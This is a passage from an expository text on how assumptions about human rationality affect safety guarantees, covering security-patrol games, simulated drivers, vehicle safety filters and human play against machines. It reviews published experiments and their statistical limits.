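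Rational verification would reject x = 0.6, where the terminal and the warehouse are equally good targets for the attacker, provided that it checked every equilibrium, including those in which he attacks the terminal. It would approve x = 0.61, where his only best response is to attack the warehouse. In a zero-sum game, the defender gains exactly what the attacker loses by a mistake, but in this game a mistake that barely lowers his payoff can be disastrous for her.

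The first deployed systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker. ARMOR, which began scheduling security staff at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, computed its patrols with DOBSS, an algorithm based on this assumption. IRIS, the scheduling system for the US Federal Air Marshals, made the same assumption.

### Eight doors and three guards

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) tested the DOBSS schedules on people. The game had eight doors, one for each terminal at the Los Angeles airport, and three pirates guarding them. A player chose one door, winning points if it was unguarded and losing points if it was guarded. Players saw the payoffs for both sides. Depending on the condition, they also saw 0, 5 or 20 earlier rounds, or were told the exact probability that each door was guarded.

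The main experiment used four sets of payoffs and 178 engineering students, with 40 students in each condition. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average. Follow-up tests brought the total to 218 people and 2,960 games.

The DOBSS schedule, which is optimal if attackers are rational, did worst in the first set of payoffs. It was designed to lead attackers to a door where the defender would average 0.39 points. Even when students saw the exact probabilities, only 12.5% chose a door that was at least that good for the defender, and the defender averaged −2.19. A maximin schedule, which assumes nothing about the attacker, would have averaged at least −1.63 whichever doors the students chose.

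Pita and colleagues proposed an alternative called COBRA. It assumes that the attacker may choose any door within a set distance of his best payoff, and it plans for whichever of these is worst for the defender. They set the distance at 2.5 points, which left three or four possible doors. COBRA also assumes that people pull the probabilities they see towards an equal chance for every door. If the true probability of a patrol is x and there are n possible patrols, the attacker acts as if it were

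α/n + (1 − α)x,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.37, COBRA averaged −0.33 in the condition where DOBSS averaged −2.19.

Students who saw the exact probabilities should have had α = 0, but the COBRA version with α = 0.37 did better in that condition. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find complicated schedules hard to evaluate. With the third set of payoffs, DOBSS beat every other schedule in the original comparison when students knew the probabilities. A COBRA schedule with α = 0.5 later averaged −1.35 against 40 new students, compared with −1.5 for DOBSS, but the researchers tried this value only after seeing the first results. The fourth set was zero-sum, so DOBSS and maximin produced the same schedule, and planning for near-best choices could not improve on it.

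Students who had seen no rounds behaved much as if every door were equally likely to be guarded. With one set of payoffs, the same 40 choices gave the defender −1.46 under a schedule that did not account for this and 0.7 under one that exploited it. But exploiting it required concentrating the guards on a few doors, and the schedules that did this performed badly once students knew the probabilities.

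### Planning for noisy attackers

COBRA assumes the attacker could choose any door within 2.5 points of the best, but no other. A quantal model replaces this cut-off with probabilities that fall gradually as a choice gets worse for the attacker. In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, published algorithms for planning patrols against attackers who choose this way. They also tried prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.

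*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reported a larger test with the same three guards and eight targets. It used seven sets of payoffs and ten schedules for each, and between 80 and 91 online workers played each of the 70 combinations. The workers saw the exact probabilities and did not learn how they had done until the end. They earned 50 cents for taking part, plus one cent per point.

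The three quantal schedules differed in their precision or in a small addition to the formula. The table shows how many times out of seven they gave the defender a significantly higher average payoff than each rival.

| Rival schedule | Sets of payoffs in which all three quantal schedules did significantly better |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 7 |
| DOBSS (perfectly rational attacker) | 6 |
| COBRA | 5 |

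Yang and colleagues used a lenient 10% significance threshold, and for one of the quantal schedules, one of the five wins over COBRA was significant only at that level. The quantal schedules also generally beat those based on prospect theory. Maximin's poor results show how its guarantee can hurt the defender. Protecting against every choice, including attacks that hardly anyone makes, leaves fewer guards for the likely targets.

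Yang and colleagues left out level-k models because these players could see the guards' probabilities and had no need to guess how the defender reasoned. Players departed from the best response because of how they evaluated their own options, not because they doubted the defender's rationality. Publishing a machine's strategy therefore doesn't make people best-respond to it, even when they can see the payoffs.

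With the small addition, the formula predicted that attackers would be especially likely to choose the least guarded target. In a further test with 80 people, the addition improved the defender's results in two sets of payoffs where losing that target carried a large penalty, and made no significant difference in two where it did not.

The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, which schedules port patrols, was the first system to use a quantal model in the field. Attacks on ports are too rare to show whether the model fits real attackers.

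### Limiting the damage from each mistake

A third approach, called MATCH, doesn't predict mistakes. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed limiting how much each mistake could cost the defender. Suppose the defender expects γ if the attacker chooses his best target. For every other target j that is not certain to be guarded, the schedule must satisfy

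γ − (defender's payoff at j) ≤ β × (attacker's best payoff − attacker's payoff at j).

With β = 1, a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 points can lower the defender's by at most 2. MATCH finds the schedule that has the highest γ among those meeting this condition. A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg schedule, and β = 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin.

For the terminal and the warehouse, β = 1 requires 10 − 11x ≤ 10x − 6, so x must be at least 16/21, or about 76%. The table compares four schedules. Its last column is calculated for a quantal attacker with a precision of 1.

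| Schedule | Guard at terminal | Defender's payoff if he attacks the warehouse | Defender's payoff if he attacks the terminal | Average against the quantal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg | 60% | −0.60 | −4.00 | −2.30 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 76% | −0.76 | −2.38 | −1.03 |
| Best against this quantal attacker | 87% | −0.87 | −1.30 | −0.90 |
| Maximin | 91% | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

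Maximin looks good here because there are only two targets. With eight, it can give up much more.

Averaged over the attacker's choices, MATCH's condition guarantees the defender at least γ − βm, where m is the attacker's average loss from mistakes. If attackers lose 0.3 points on average, the defender in the example gets at least −0.76 − 0.3 = −1.06. The guarantee holds for any pattern of mistakes and needs no formula for how people choose. To use it in verification, an engineer would only have to show that attackers' average loss from mistakes is small.

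To calculate that mistake, the engineer must know how much attackers value each target. Suppose a successful attack on the terminal is worth 8 to the attacker instead of 6. Under the strong Stackelberg schedule, he then expects 3.2 from the terminal and 2.4 from the warehouse, so a perfectly rational attacker chooses the terminal and the defender gets −4. The MATCH schedule leaves more room for error, because he still prefers the warehouse unless the terminal is worth more than 12.8 to him. The maximin schedule can be computed without estimating his payoffs.

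Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a quantal schedule in 104 sets of payoffs, using 363 online workers who played 8,823 games. Four sets came from earlier work. MATCH did significantly better in two of these, and there was no significant difference in the other two. The researchers picked the remaining 100 from 1,000 sets they generated, ranging from sets where the two schedules were nearly identical to sets where they differed most. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100, the quantal schedule did significantly better in 6, and 52 were inconclusive. Only 25 to 42 people played each set, so the tests could have missed real differences in the inconclusive cases.

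The quantal model also predicted people's choices poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets, and the quantal schedule won in only 3 of the other 17.

The model had used a precision of 0.75 throughout, so Pita and colleagues fitted a separate precision for 15 of the sets that MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random choice, to 1.39. In a new test with 41 people, MATCH still did significantly better in 8 of the 15, and the rest were inconclusive. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the quantal schedule because it includes only sets that MATCH had already won. But the test rejected the quantal model's predictions in all 15, even with the fitted precisions.

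### When the attacker model is wrong

A quantal schedule can be useful even if its model of the attacker is inaccurate. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied a defender who places decoys in a computer network to trap intruders. Their networks had 8 or 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities, but the intruders were simulated.

They traced most of the weakness of strong Stackelberg schedules to ties. Such a schedule often makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the model assumes he picks the one that is best for the defender. A quantal attacker is equally likely to pick any of them, so the defender's expected payoff is the average. In the terminal example, the average of −0.6 and −4 is −2.3, which is 1.7 worse than the model predicts. A small change in the schedule hardly helps against this attacker, who still attacks the terminal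 48% of the time at x = 0.61 and a precision of 1.

In one of the 16-machine games, the strong Stackelberg schedule had a predicted payoff of −76.92 for the defender and yielded about −77.4 against quantal attackers. With an older method of scoring the vulnerabilities, the predicted payoff was −63.1 and the schedule yielded about −80. The gap depends on how differently the defender values the tied targets.

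Rahman and colleagues then separately varied the precision they planned for and the precision of the simulated attackers, using six values for each in four games. The quantal schedule beat the strong Stackelberg schedule in all 144 combinations. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, the gains were small, at 0.03 to 0.49 points. They also report gains of 46% to 175% from 25 altered versions of the game, but each version has its own payoff scale, so these percentages can't be compared with the gains in points.

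Rahman and colleagues ran a harder test, using attackers who don't follow the quantal formula. They tested a single fixed quantal schedule, planned for a precision of 2, against 18 simulated attackers of several kinds.

- It did better than the strong Stackelberg schedule against 12 of them, including all those whose errors followed a bell curve. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who treated nearly equal targets as tied and chose the one that hurt the defender most.
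- Against two attackers who chose at random or almost at random, the schedules were effectively equal.
- It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers who always or usually chose a single best target.

Planning for noise led to only small losses in this game because the two schedules protected almost the same machines. The simulations can't show how often real intruders behave like any of the 18 simulated ones. A perfect opponent can do much more damage when a quantal schedule differs more from the cautious one, as in the Goofspiel example.

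*Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* points out that models fitted to past attacks ignore how returning attackers adapt after a success or a failure. A schedule tuned to last year's attacks may therefore lose its advantage once attackers respond to it. The maximin guarantee doesn't depend on past attacks, so it still holds against an attacker who learns, as long as he cannot find out where the guards will be that day.

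## Driving: behavioural models of people inside safety checks

As the merging game showed, a worst-case guarantee can mean that a car never merges, so engineers also model what drivers are likely to do. They use these models in simulators that test a car before it reaches the road and in monitors that check it while it drives.

### Highway traffic made of level-k drivers

According to one estimate, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as reliable as human drivers. Simulation is much faster, but it needs simulated drivers who respond to the car. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) simulated a three-lane highway with level-k drivers, each of whom best-responds to drivers one level lower.

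The level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead gets too close, and otherwise keeps the same speed and lane. The level-1 driver is a single learner trained by reinforcement learning in level-0 traffic. Training penalised it far more for entering another car's safety zone than for driving slowly, following closely or making unnecessary manoeuvres. The level-2 driver is then trained in level-1 traffic. There is no level-3 driver because level-3 players are rare in laboratory experiments.

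The simulated drivers see only roughly what a person might notice, such as whether each of the five nearest cars is close or far and whether it is approaching. This still gives 177,147 possible observations. When an observation had come up too rarely in training for the driver to learn a response, Li and colleagues had the driver follow the level-0 rule. The simulated drivers are therefore least like level-k reasoners in unusual situations, and those situations may matter most for safety.

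Li and colleagues tested two automated controllers. One plans for the worst the two cars behind it could do. The other compares all 49 sequences of two actions, assuming every other car keeps its speed and lane. In level-0 traffic, neither controller violated a safety zone, a box of 6 by 2 metres around each car.

The researchers then mixed 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, and ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds for each number of cars on the road. Both controllers now had many violations. With 20 cars, the controller that looks two actions ahead committed a violation in 31.8% of runs. Tuning two of its settings for safety reduced this to 27.5%, which is still about one violation every ten minutes of driving. Many violations happened when the controlled car pulled out to overtake just as the car in front changed lanes, or as a car two lanes over moved into the same space.

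### Intersections without traffic lights

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to four-way intersections, T-junctions and roundabouts. These have too many possible situations for the earlier training method. Instead, each driver predicts what the others will do, assuming they are one level lower, and searches every one-second sequence of four actions for the best one. The driver takes the first action and repeats the search a quarter of a second later. To make the simulator fast, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate these choices, and it matched 97.8% of them on new data.

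The level-0 driver here treats all other cars as stationary, in effect assuming that they will give way. A level-1 driver expects this aggressive driving and yields. A level-2 driver expects others to yield and goes first. Several level-1 drivers who meet may wait for each other indefinitely, and several level-2 drivers may collide. On the highway, the level-0 driver stayed in lane and braked. The same level can therefore be cautious in one simulator and aggressive in the other, so a controller that copes with level-2 drivers in one may not cope with them in the other.

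Tian and colleagues also tested two controllers, with 2,000 runs for each combination of traffic density and driver type. An adaptive controller estimated each driver's level and best-responded to it. A rule-based controller gave way to any car within 14 metres whose path crossed its own. The adaptive controller did better, but the test favoured it because the simulator contained only the drivers it was built for, who were all level 1 or level 2 and had a particular set of goals.

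The rule-based controller shows how the choice of simulated drivers can affect a design. When every other driver was level 1, a give-way distance of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well, because the others nearly always yielded. With level-2 drivers on the road, the same setting caused many collisions. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in all the traffic tested. But being more cautious was not always safer. In one run with the 14-metre setting, the controlled car stopped in a roundabout for a car still some way off, and another driver, who expected it to keep going, hit it.

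### Why passing these tests is not a proof

If a controller completes 10,000 independent simulated runs without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000 runs. This bound applies only to drivers who behave like the simulated ones.

The choice of drivers is the larger problem. The two highway controllers had no violations in level-0 traffic and many in mixed traffic. A formal proof of their safety in level-0 traffic would also have missed the violations in mixed traffic, because it would have covered only drivers who never change lanes.

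There is little evidence that the mixed traffic resembles real traffic either. Li and colleagues took their 10/60/30 split from a laboratory study of coordination games, and people's levels carried over poorly even between two kinds of number games. Tian and colleagues reproduced two recorded scenes at a T-junction in their simulator. They also compared the simulated cars' average speeds with those in 56 recorded scenarios there and found similar trends, although the simulated cars were slower. Average speed is a weak test of a model meant mainly to predict who gives way.

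Li and colleagues present simulation as a complement to road tests and formal methods. Simulation is good at finding failures, such as the two lane-change conflicts, which engineers can then fix or reproduce on a test track.

### Working backwards from a collision

A safety monitor, or safety filter, checks the car's actions as it drives. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as an automated process that steps in only when the planned action would compromise future safety. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument depends on the monitor.

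The monitor has to detect when it is almost too late to act. Suppose an automated car is following a human driver, with both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The automated car can brake at 5 m/s² and the human at up to 8 m/s². A car that brakes at rate a from speed v needs v²/2a metres to stop, so the human can stop in as little as 25 metres, while the automated car needs 40. Ignoring reaction time, the automated car can always avoid a collision only if the gap is at least 15 metres.

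Backward reachability does this calculation for every combination of positions, speeds and directions. It treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the car tries to avoid a collision and the human tries to cause one. Write g(x) for the safety margin in state x, such as the distance between the cars minus the smallest acceptable distance. In discrete time, the value of the game satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵣ minₕ V(f(x, r, h)) },

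where r is the car's control, h is the human's, and f gives the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it plays as well as possible against the worst the human can do. In other words, it is the car's security level when the payoff is its closest approach to a collision.

To find V, the computer starts from the collision states and works backwards. At each step, it adds any state from which the human can force the system into the unsafe set, whatever the car does. The result is the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the car cannot guarantee avoiding a collision. When the car reaches the edge of the tube, the monitor overrides the planner and applies the control that maximises the guaranteed margin.

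This guarantee doesn't assume that drivers are rational. It only requires correct limits on how the two cars can move and accurate sensing of where they are. But the monitor has to treat every nearby driver as if they were trying to crash. Researchers still use this worst-case assumption. In one test problem in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), the human tries to cause a collision and can turn twice as fast as the car.

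A model of the driver can shrink the tube by ruling out some controls. If the model rules out the driver ahead braking harder than 6 m/s², the required gap falls from 15 metres to 6.7. But if the gap is 10 metres and she brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car hits her car at about 25 km/h, even if it brakes as hard as it can from the same moment.

### Dropping unlikely controls and restoring them

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposed a monitor that rules out controls only while the driver seems to fit the model. The paper models the encounter as a Stackelberg game in which the driver may move first or respond. In both roles she follows a form of quantal response, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(λR), where R is her total reward along it. The reward covers speed, comfort,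 progress, keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions, with weights estimated from recorded driving.

The monitor repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It compares the driver's recent movements with what the model predicts for each role and for precisions of 0.1, 1 and 20, and updates the probability of each combination.
2. It averages the predictions using those probabilities, and drops any future trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
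3. It finds the most extreme acceleration and steering in the trajectories that remain.
4. It uses the backward reachable tube for a driver limited to that range.

Precision serves a different purpose here than in the laboratory games. A low value means that the model predicts this driver badly, perhaps because she is distracted or because she is driving well towards a goal that the model leaves out. Whatever the reason, the model then treats all trajectories as almost equally likely, so few or none fall below the threshold and the monitor goes back to assuming the worst case.

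For example, suppose the monitor considers 25 trajectories, one of which is a sudden swerve. The swerve's probability is almost zero if the driver's precision is high and about 1 in 25, or 4%, if it is very low. If the monitor assigns a 1% probability to very low precision, the swerve's overall probability is about 0.04%, and the monitor ignores it. Suppose the driver then does something that is 40 times as likely at very low precision as at high precision. The probability of very low precision rises to 29% and that of the swerve to 1.2%, so the monitor guards against the swerve again.

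One surprising action can therefore be enough to restore the dropped controls, but only after the monitor detects it. If the swerve itself is the first sign of trouble, the monitor may not have been guarding against it. The effect of the threshold also depends on how finely the designers divide the driver's options. If there are more than 1,000 trajectories and all are equally likely, each has a probability below 0.001, and the monitor would drop every trajectory when it should keep them all.

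Tian and colleagues compared this monitor with the worst-case version in 20 simulated interactions for each type of driver in each setting. The table shows the average number of time steps during which the monitor took over from the planner.

| Setting | Simulated driver | Worst-case monitor | Model-based monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | Fits the model, with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
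| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway lane change | Fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway lane change | Fits the model, with noise | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway lane change | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions with either monitor. In the roundabout, the model-based monitor took over about 80% less often than the worst-case monitor when drivers fit the model. The paper's text gives the reduction as about 20%, which does not match these figures. With the distracted driver, the model-based monitor detected the poor fit and behaved almost exactly like the worst-case monitor.

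Tian and colleagues then removed each part of the method in turn. With its confidence in the game model fixed at the maximum, the monitor took over for only 11.3 time steps with the distracted driver in the roundabout, and 25% of the runs ended in a collision. When its confidence could still fall but it used a model in which drivers ignore the car, there were no collisions with a driver who fit the game model. But it took over for 24.7 time steps, about as many as the worst-case monitor, because its model never predicted that the driver would make room.

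These results support the design, but they are weak evidence of safety. If 20 independent runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The distracted driver was also easy to detect because she held the same controls throughout. Someone who drives normally for ten seconds and then looks at her phone would be a harder test.

The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as automated. The model-based monitor would have intervened in fewer of these encounters than the worst-case monitor, though it would still have stopped some actions that the human drivers took. Because recorded cars can't react, the replay could not show what the other driver would have done once the monitor took over.

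### Planning to learn about the person

The 2021 monitor updates its model of the driver as it runs, but its safety calculation doesn't account for what it will learn in the next few seconds. Later work accounts for this learning. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, modelled a person who responds to the robot's plan, and let the robot influence that person only while it had a safe way to back out. They tested the method in a simulated task in which a person and a robot handle objects together.

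*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a car that meets someone crossing a road. The car must infer whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, and which of nine places they are heading for. Its filter is based on the same zero-sum game as before, but the state now includes the car's beliefs about the person. Once an explanation of the person's behaviour becomes unlikely enough, the filter stops guarding against movements that only that explanation allows.

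In 1,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause failures, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of runs, compared with 77.7% when its filter ignored beliefs. An exact worst-case filter should be at least as safe as one that uses beliefs, provided the car starts from a safe state. But exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about seven dimensions, and this problem has 18, so both filters were neural-network approximations with no safety guarantee.

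In theory, the belief-based filter is safe if the person's movement always stays within the range the car has inferred. This condition is the rationality assumption in a new form. Hu used 20,000 simulated runs to measure how much safety depends on it. The person moved outside the inferred range in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (0.5%) were unsafe.

Hu then turned the test results into a guarantee that does not require the inference to be perfect. If k of N independent runs fail, the method certifies a failure rate ε for which

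Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ 0.00001.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. With 438 failures in 20,000 runs, this certifies that at least 97.34% of runs are safe. Hu also trained a program to recognise starting situations in which the car would probably misjudge the person. Excluding those situations reduced the failures to 107 and raised the certified share of safe runs to 99.21%. In an excluded situation, the car has to hand over control or use a more cautious filter.

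A certified level of 99.21% still allows up to 79 failures in 10,000 ten-second encounters, and it applies only to the one simulated opponent used in the test. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent. That expectation is plausible but not part of the proof.

### When people react to the safety filter

Many recent guarantees use conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from past prediction errors and doesn't require a model of how people reason. If a margin of two metres would have covered 95% of the errors in recorded encounters, it should cover about 95% of future errors, as long as people keep behaving as they did in the recordings.

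Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, used a related method to widen a robot's margin when people's movements are hard to predict. In simulated crowds, the robot collided with someone in 3.0% of runs, compared with 38.8% for a filter that ignored this uncertainty. With a fixed margin, it collided in 10.2% of runs. It also reached its goal in only 31.6%, compared with 84.8% with the adaptive margin. However, Gonzales and colleagues trained their model of pedestrians on recordings with no robot present, and their guarantee covers only a single 0.1-second time step. If each step were 99% safe and independent of the others, 55% of eight-second encounters would include at least one unsafe step.

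The larger difficulty is that people respond when a new margin changes how the robot moves. Suppose engineers record drivers around a car that always waits, and use the recordings to set a margin for a car that merges. Drivers who meet the merging car may brake, accelerate or change lanes in ways the engineers didn't record. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift, and Hu's certificate explicitly assumes that it doesn't happen.

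Researchers have proposed several corrections. Binny recalculates the margin repeatedly as people adapt to the controller, and gives conditions under which the process settles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead adds an allowance for how much behaviour could change each time the controller changes. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the margin from the simulation. The simulation requires a model of human behaviour, which conformal prediction had seemed to make unnecessary.

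Studies with real people suggest that the shift is not minor. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people in a driving simulator responded significantly differently to an automated car that yielded, one that did not, and one that reacted to them. In the merging study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), no participant said that the other cars' behaviour had left their own completely unchanged.

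Those two studies measured how people respond to a car, but did not test whether a safety filter's guarantee holds. The interactive tests of the filters by Pandya, Hu and Gonzales and their colleagues, like those of the 2021 monitor, used only simulated people. To check one of these guarantees, researchers would have to let people drive or walk around the finished system, count how often they do something the filter has ruled out, and repeat the count whenever an update changes how the system behaves.

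## Playing against a machine: do the findings carry over?

Most of the experiments so far had people play against people, whereas the proofs concern people who face a machine. People may play differently against a machine because they care less about how well it does or expect it to reason differently from a person. Neither difference makes them better at working out their own best action.

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer opponents. Overall, people played more selfishly and closer to equilibrium than they did against other people. They may care less about a computer opponent or have different beliefs about it, and some experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

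### Equal trust, less cooperation

For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues recruited nearly 2,000 people online to play one-shot games against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent copied the way people had played. In the first four experiments, the researchers told participants that the agent was being developed to reason like a human. They also asked participants what they expected the other player to do.

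In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. In Chicken, the players are like two drivers who both want to go first. Each gets 70 if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

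| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any game. They cooperated less with the AI only in games where they could gain by taking advantage of a cooperative partner. In another game, the partner had taken a risk for the participant's benefit with nothing extra to gain. Of the participants who could return the favour, 43% did so when the partner was a person and 22% when it was the AI. Those who took advantage of the AI also reported feeling less guilty than those who took advantage of a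 person.

The second player in the Trust game, like a centipede player at the last move, has no later move by the partner to predict. Beliefs about what the partner will do next therefore cannot explain the fall from 75% with human partners to 34% with AI agents, and neither can the arithmetic, which is the same in both cases. This supports the view that altruism, or something like it, explains part of the passing in the centipede game. But a third of second players still gave up 60 cents for the sake of an AI agent that had no use for money.

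The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are weaker, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests and both differences would be borderline under the usual two-sided test. When they repeated Trust and Chicken with other descriptions of the AI, the Trust result held, but more people cooperated with the AI in Chicken than before. The effect may also depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that 600 people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with people in the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

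Public good games show how far people still depart from equilibrium when they have no human opponents to care about. Each player can keep some money or contribute it to a fund that benefits the group, and keeping it all is the dominant action for anyone who cares only about money. According to March, contributions are around 50% lower when the other players are computers, and researchers attribute most of the remaining contributions to confusion. Simpler games and clearer instructions reduce this confusion.

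### Bargaining with a robot that plays the equilibrium

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) directly separated the effects of concern for fairness from those of failures to calculate. Two players had up to three rounds to divide $5. They took turns making offers, and the amount halved each time an offer was rejected. In the last round, the first player could keep nearly all of the remaining $1.25. In the second round, the other player would therefore have to offer her $1.25 of the $2.50, leaving himself $1.25. So in equilibrium she offers him $1.25 at the start.

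| Opponent | Average opening offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| A robot that plays the subgame-perfect equilibrium | $1.84 |
| The same robot, after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |

If fairness were the only reason for generous offers, people would have offered the robot $1.25. Replacing the person with a robot closed 27 cents (31%) of the 86-cent gap between that amount and what participants offered people, and instruction closed the rest. The researchers also recorded which amounts participants looked at. Without instruction, participants did not look at the later rounds in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. Most of them seem not to have done the calculation, rather than to have done it and rejected the answer.

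Part of the remaining gap may come from uncertainty about the robot. March reports that participants knew only that it played to make as much money as possible, so some may have doubted that it would accept a low offer. Doubts about the opponent do matter when the opponent is a person. When Johnson and colleagues matched trained players with untrained ones, offers were halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

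Other experiments removed this uncertainty by telling participants exactly how the computer would play. The results in March's survey depend on the game. In an experimental asset market, mispricing fell by half when one person traded with computers that followed a known equilibrium strategy. In auctions, people bid much as they did against other people. In a set of two-by-two games solvable by iterated dominance, a computer opponent improved choices only partly, and mainly for people with high cognitive ability. Knowing the computer's strategy seems to help people who can work out how to respond to it.

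### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

There is much less evidence about language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player number-guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average and a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, without feedback in between.

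The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, mostly because the number of students who chose 0 rose from 3 to 11. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7.

Six of the 11 students who chose 0 said the models would be able to reason their way to it. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so everyone would share the prize. Students who had shown strong reasoning in other tasks were more likely to choose 0 against the models. The paper puts the number of these strong reasoners at 12 in one place and 17 in another, so its figures for them are unreliable.

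The order of the tasks may explain part of the shift, because every student had already thought about the game before playing it against the models. In three of the four sessions, students had also played other versions before they played this one against people. In those sessions, the difference between the averages was only 4.1 and no longer significant. The share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase was of borderline significance (p = 0.066).

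The students who expected the models to play the equilibrium were wrong, since both models guessed 50. Any lower guess would have beaten them, so the mistake did not hurt these students. The models were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Models and people's expectations of them have changed a great deal since.

Barak and Costa-Gomes also tested whether students could find a best response when they already knew their opponents' choices. The students saw eight computer-generated guesses on the screen and had a calculator. Of the 72 students, 59 found a best response. The other 18% failed even though they didn't have to predict any choices.

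Beliefs about an opponent's skill can also make people take more risks. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, used a game in which two people take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win. Winning pays 200 points for the second player and 500 for the first, and losing pays 50, so it is worth asking to go first if the chance p that the opponent will slip up satisfies

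500p + 50(1 − p) > 200,

or p > 1/3. Experienced players asked to go first significantly more often when they knew that their opponent was new to the game. Only one player can win, so generosity cannot explain this. The opponents were all people, but a driver who thinks that automated cars always brake in time might gamble in the same way by cutting in closer.

### Many rounds with the same algorithm

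When people meet the same machine repeatedly, cooperating with it can be in their own interest. March reports that in early prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperated more with programs that responded to their choices than with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. They also cooperated more with tit-for-tat, a responsive program that copies the other player's last move, than with each other.

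More complicated algorithms may need to explain their play to get people to cooperate. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) let an algorithm called S# send short messages from a fixed list before each round. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that S# established cooperation with people in a variety of games when it could send messages, but often failed without them. Without messages, it cooperated far better with machines like itself than with people. A designer who tested such a system only against copies of itself would therefore overestimate how much its users would cooperate.

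Telling people they are playing a machine can also undo the cooperation. Karpus and colleagues cite a later experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed once people knew. But in a market experiment, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that collusion did not change significantly when people knew for certain that one of the firms used an algorithm.

People also learn to exploit machines. In repeated zero-sum games, participants found and used the weaknesses of computer opponents, even when the researchers had told them little about the program and it adapted to their play. In an experiment with competing firms, people beat several simple learning rules, including fictitious play, but not a rule that imitated successful choices. A machine that does well against new users may therefore do worse as they get to know it, and a test with inexperienced participants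 would not detect this decline.

### When the machine acts for somebody

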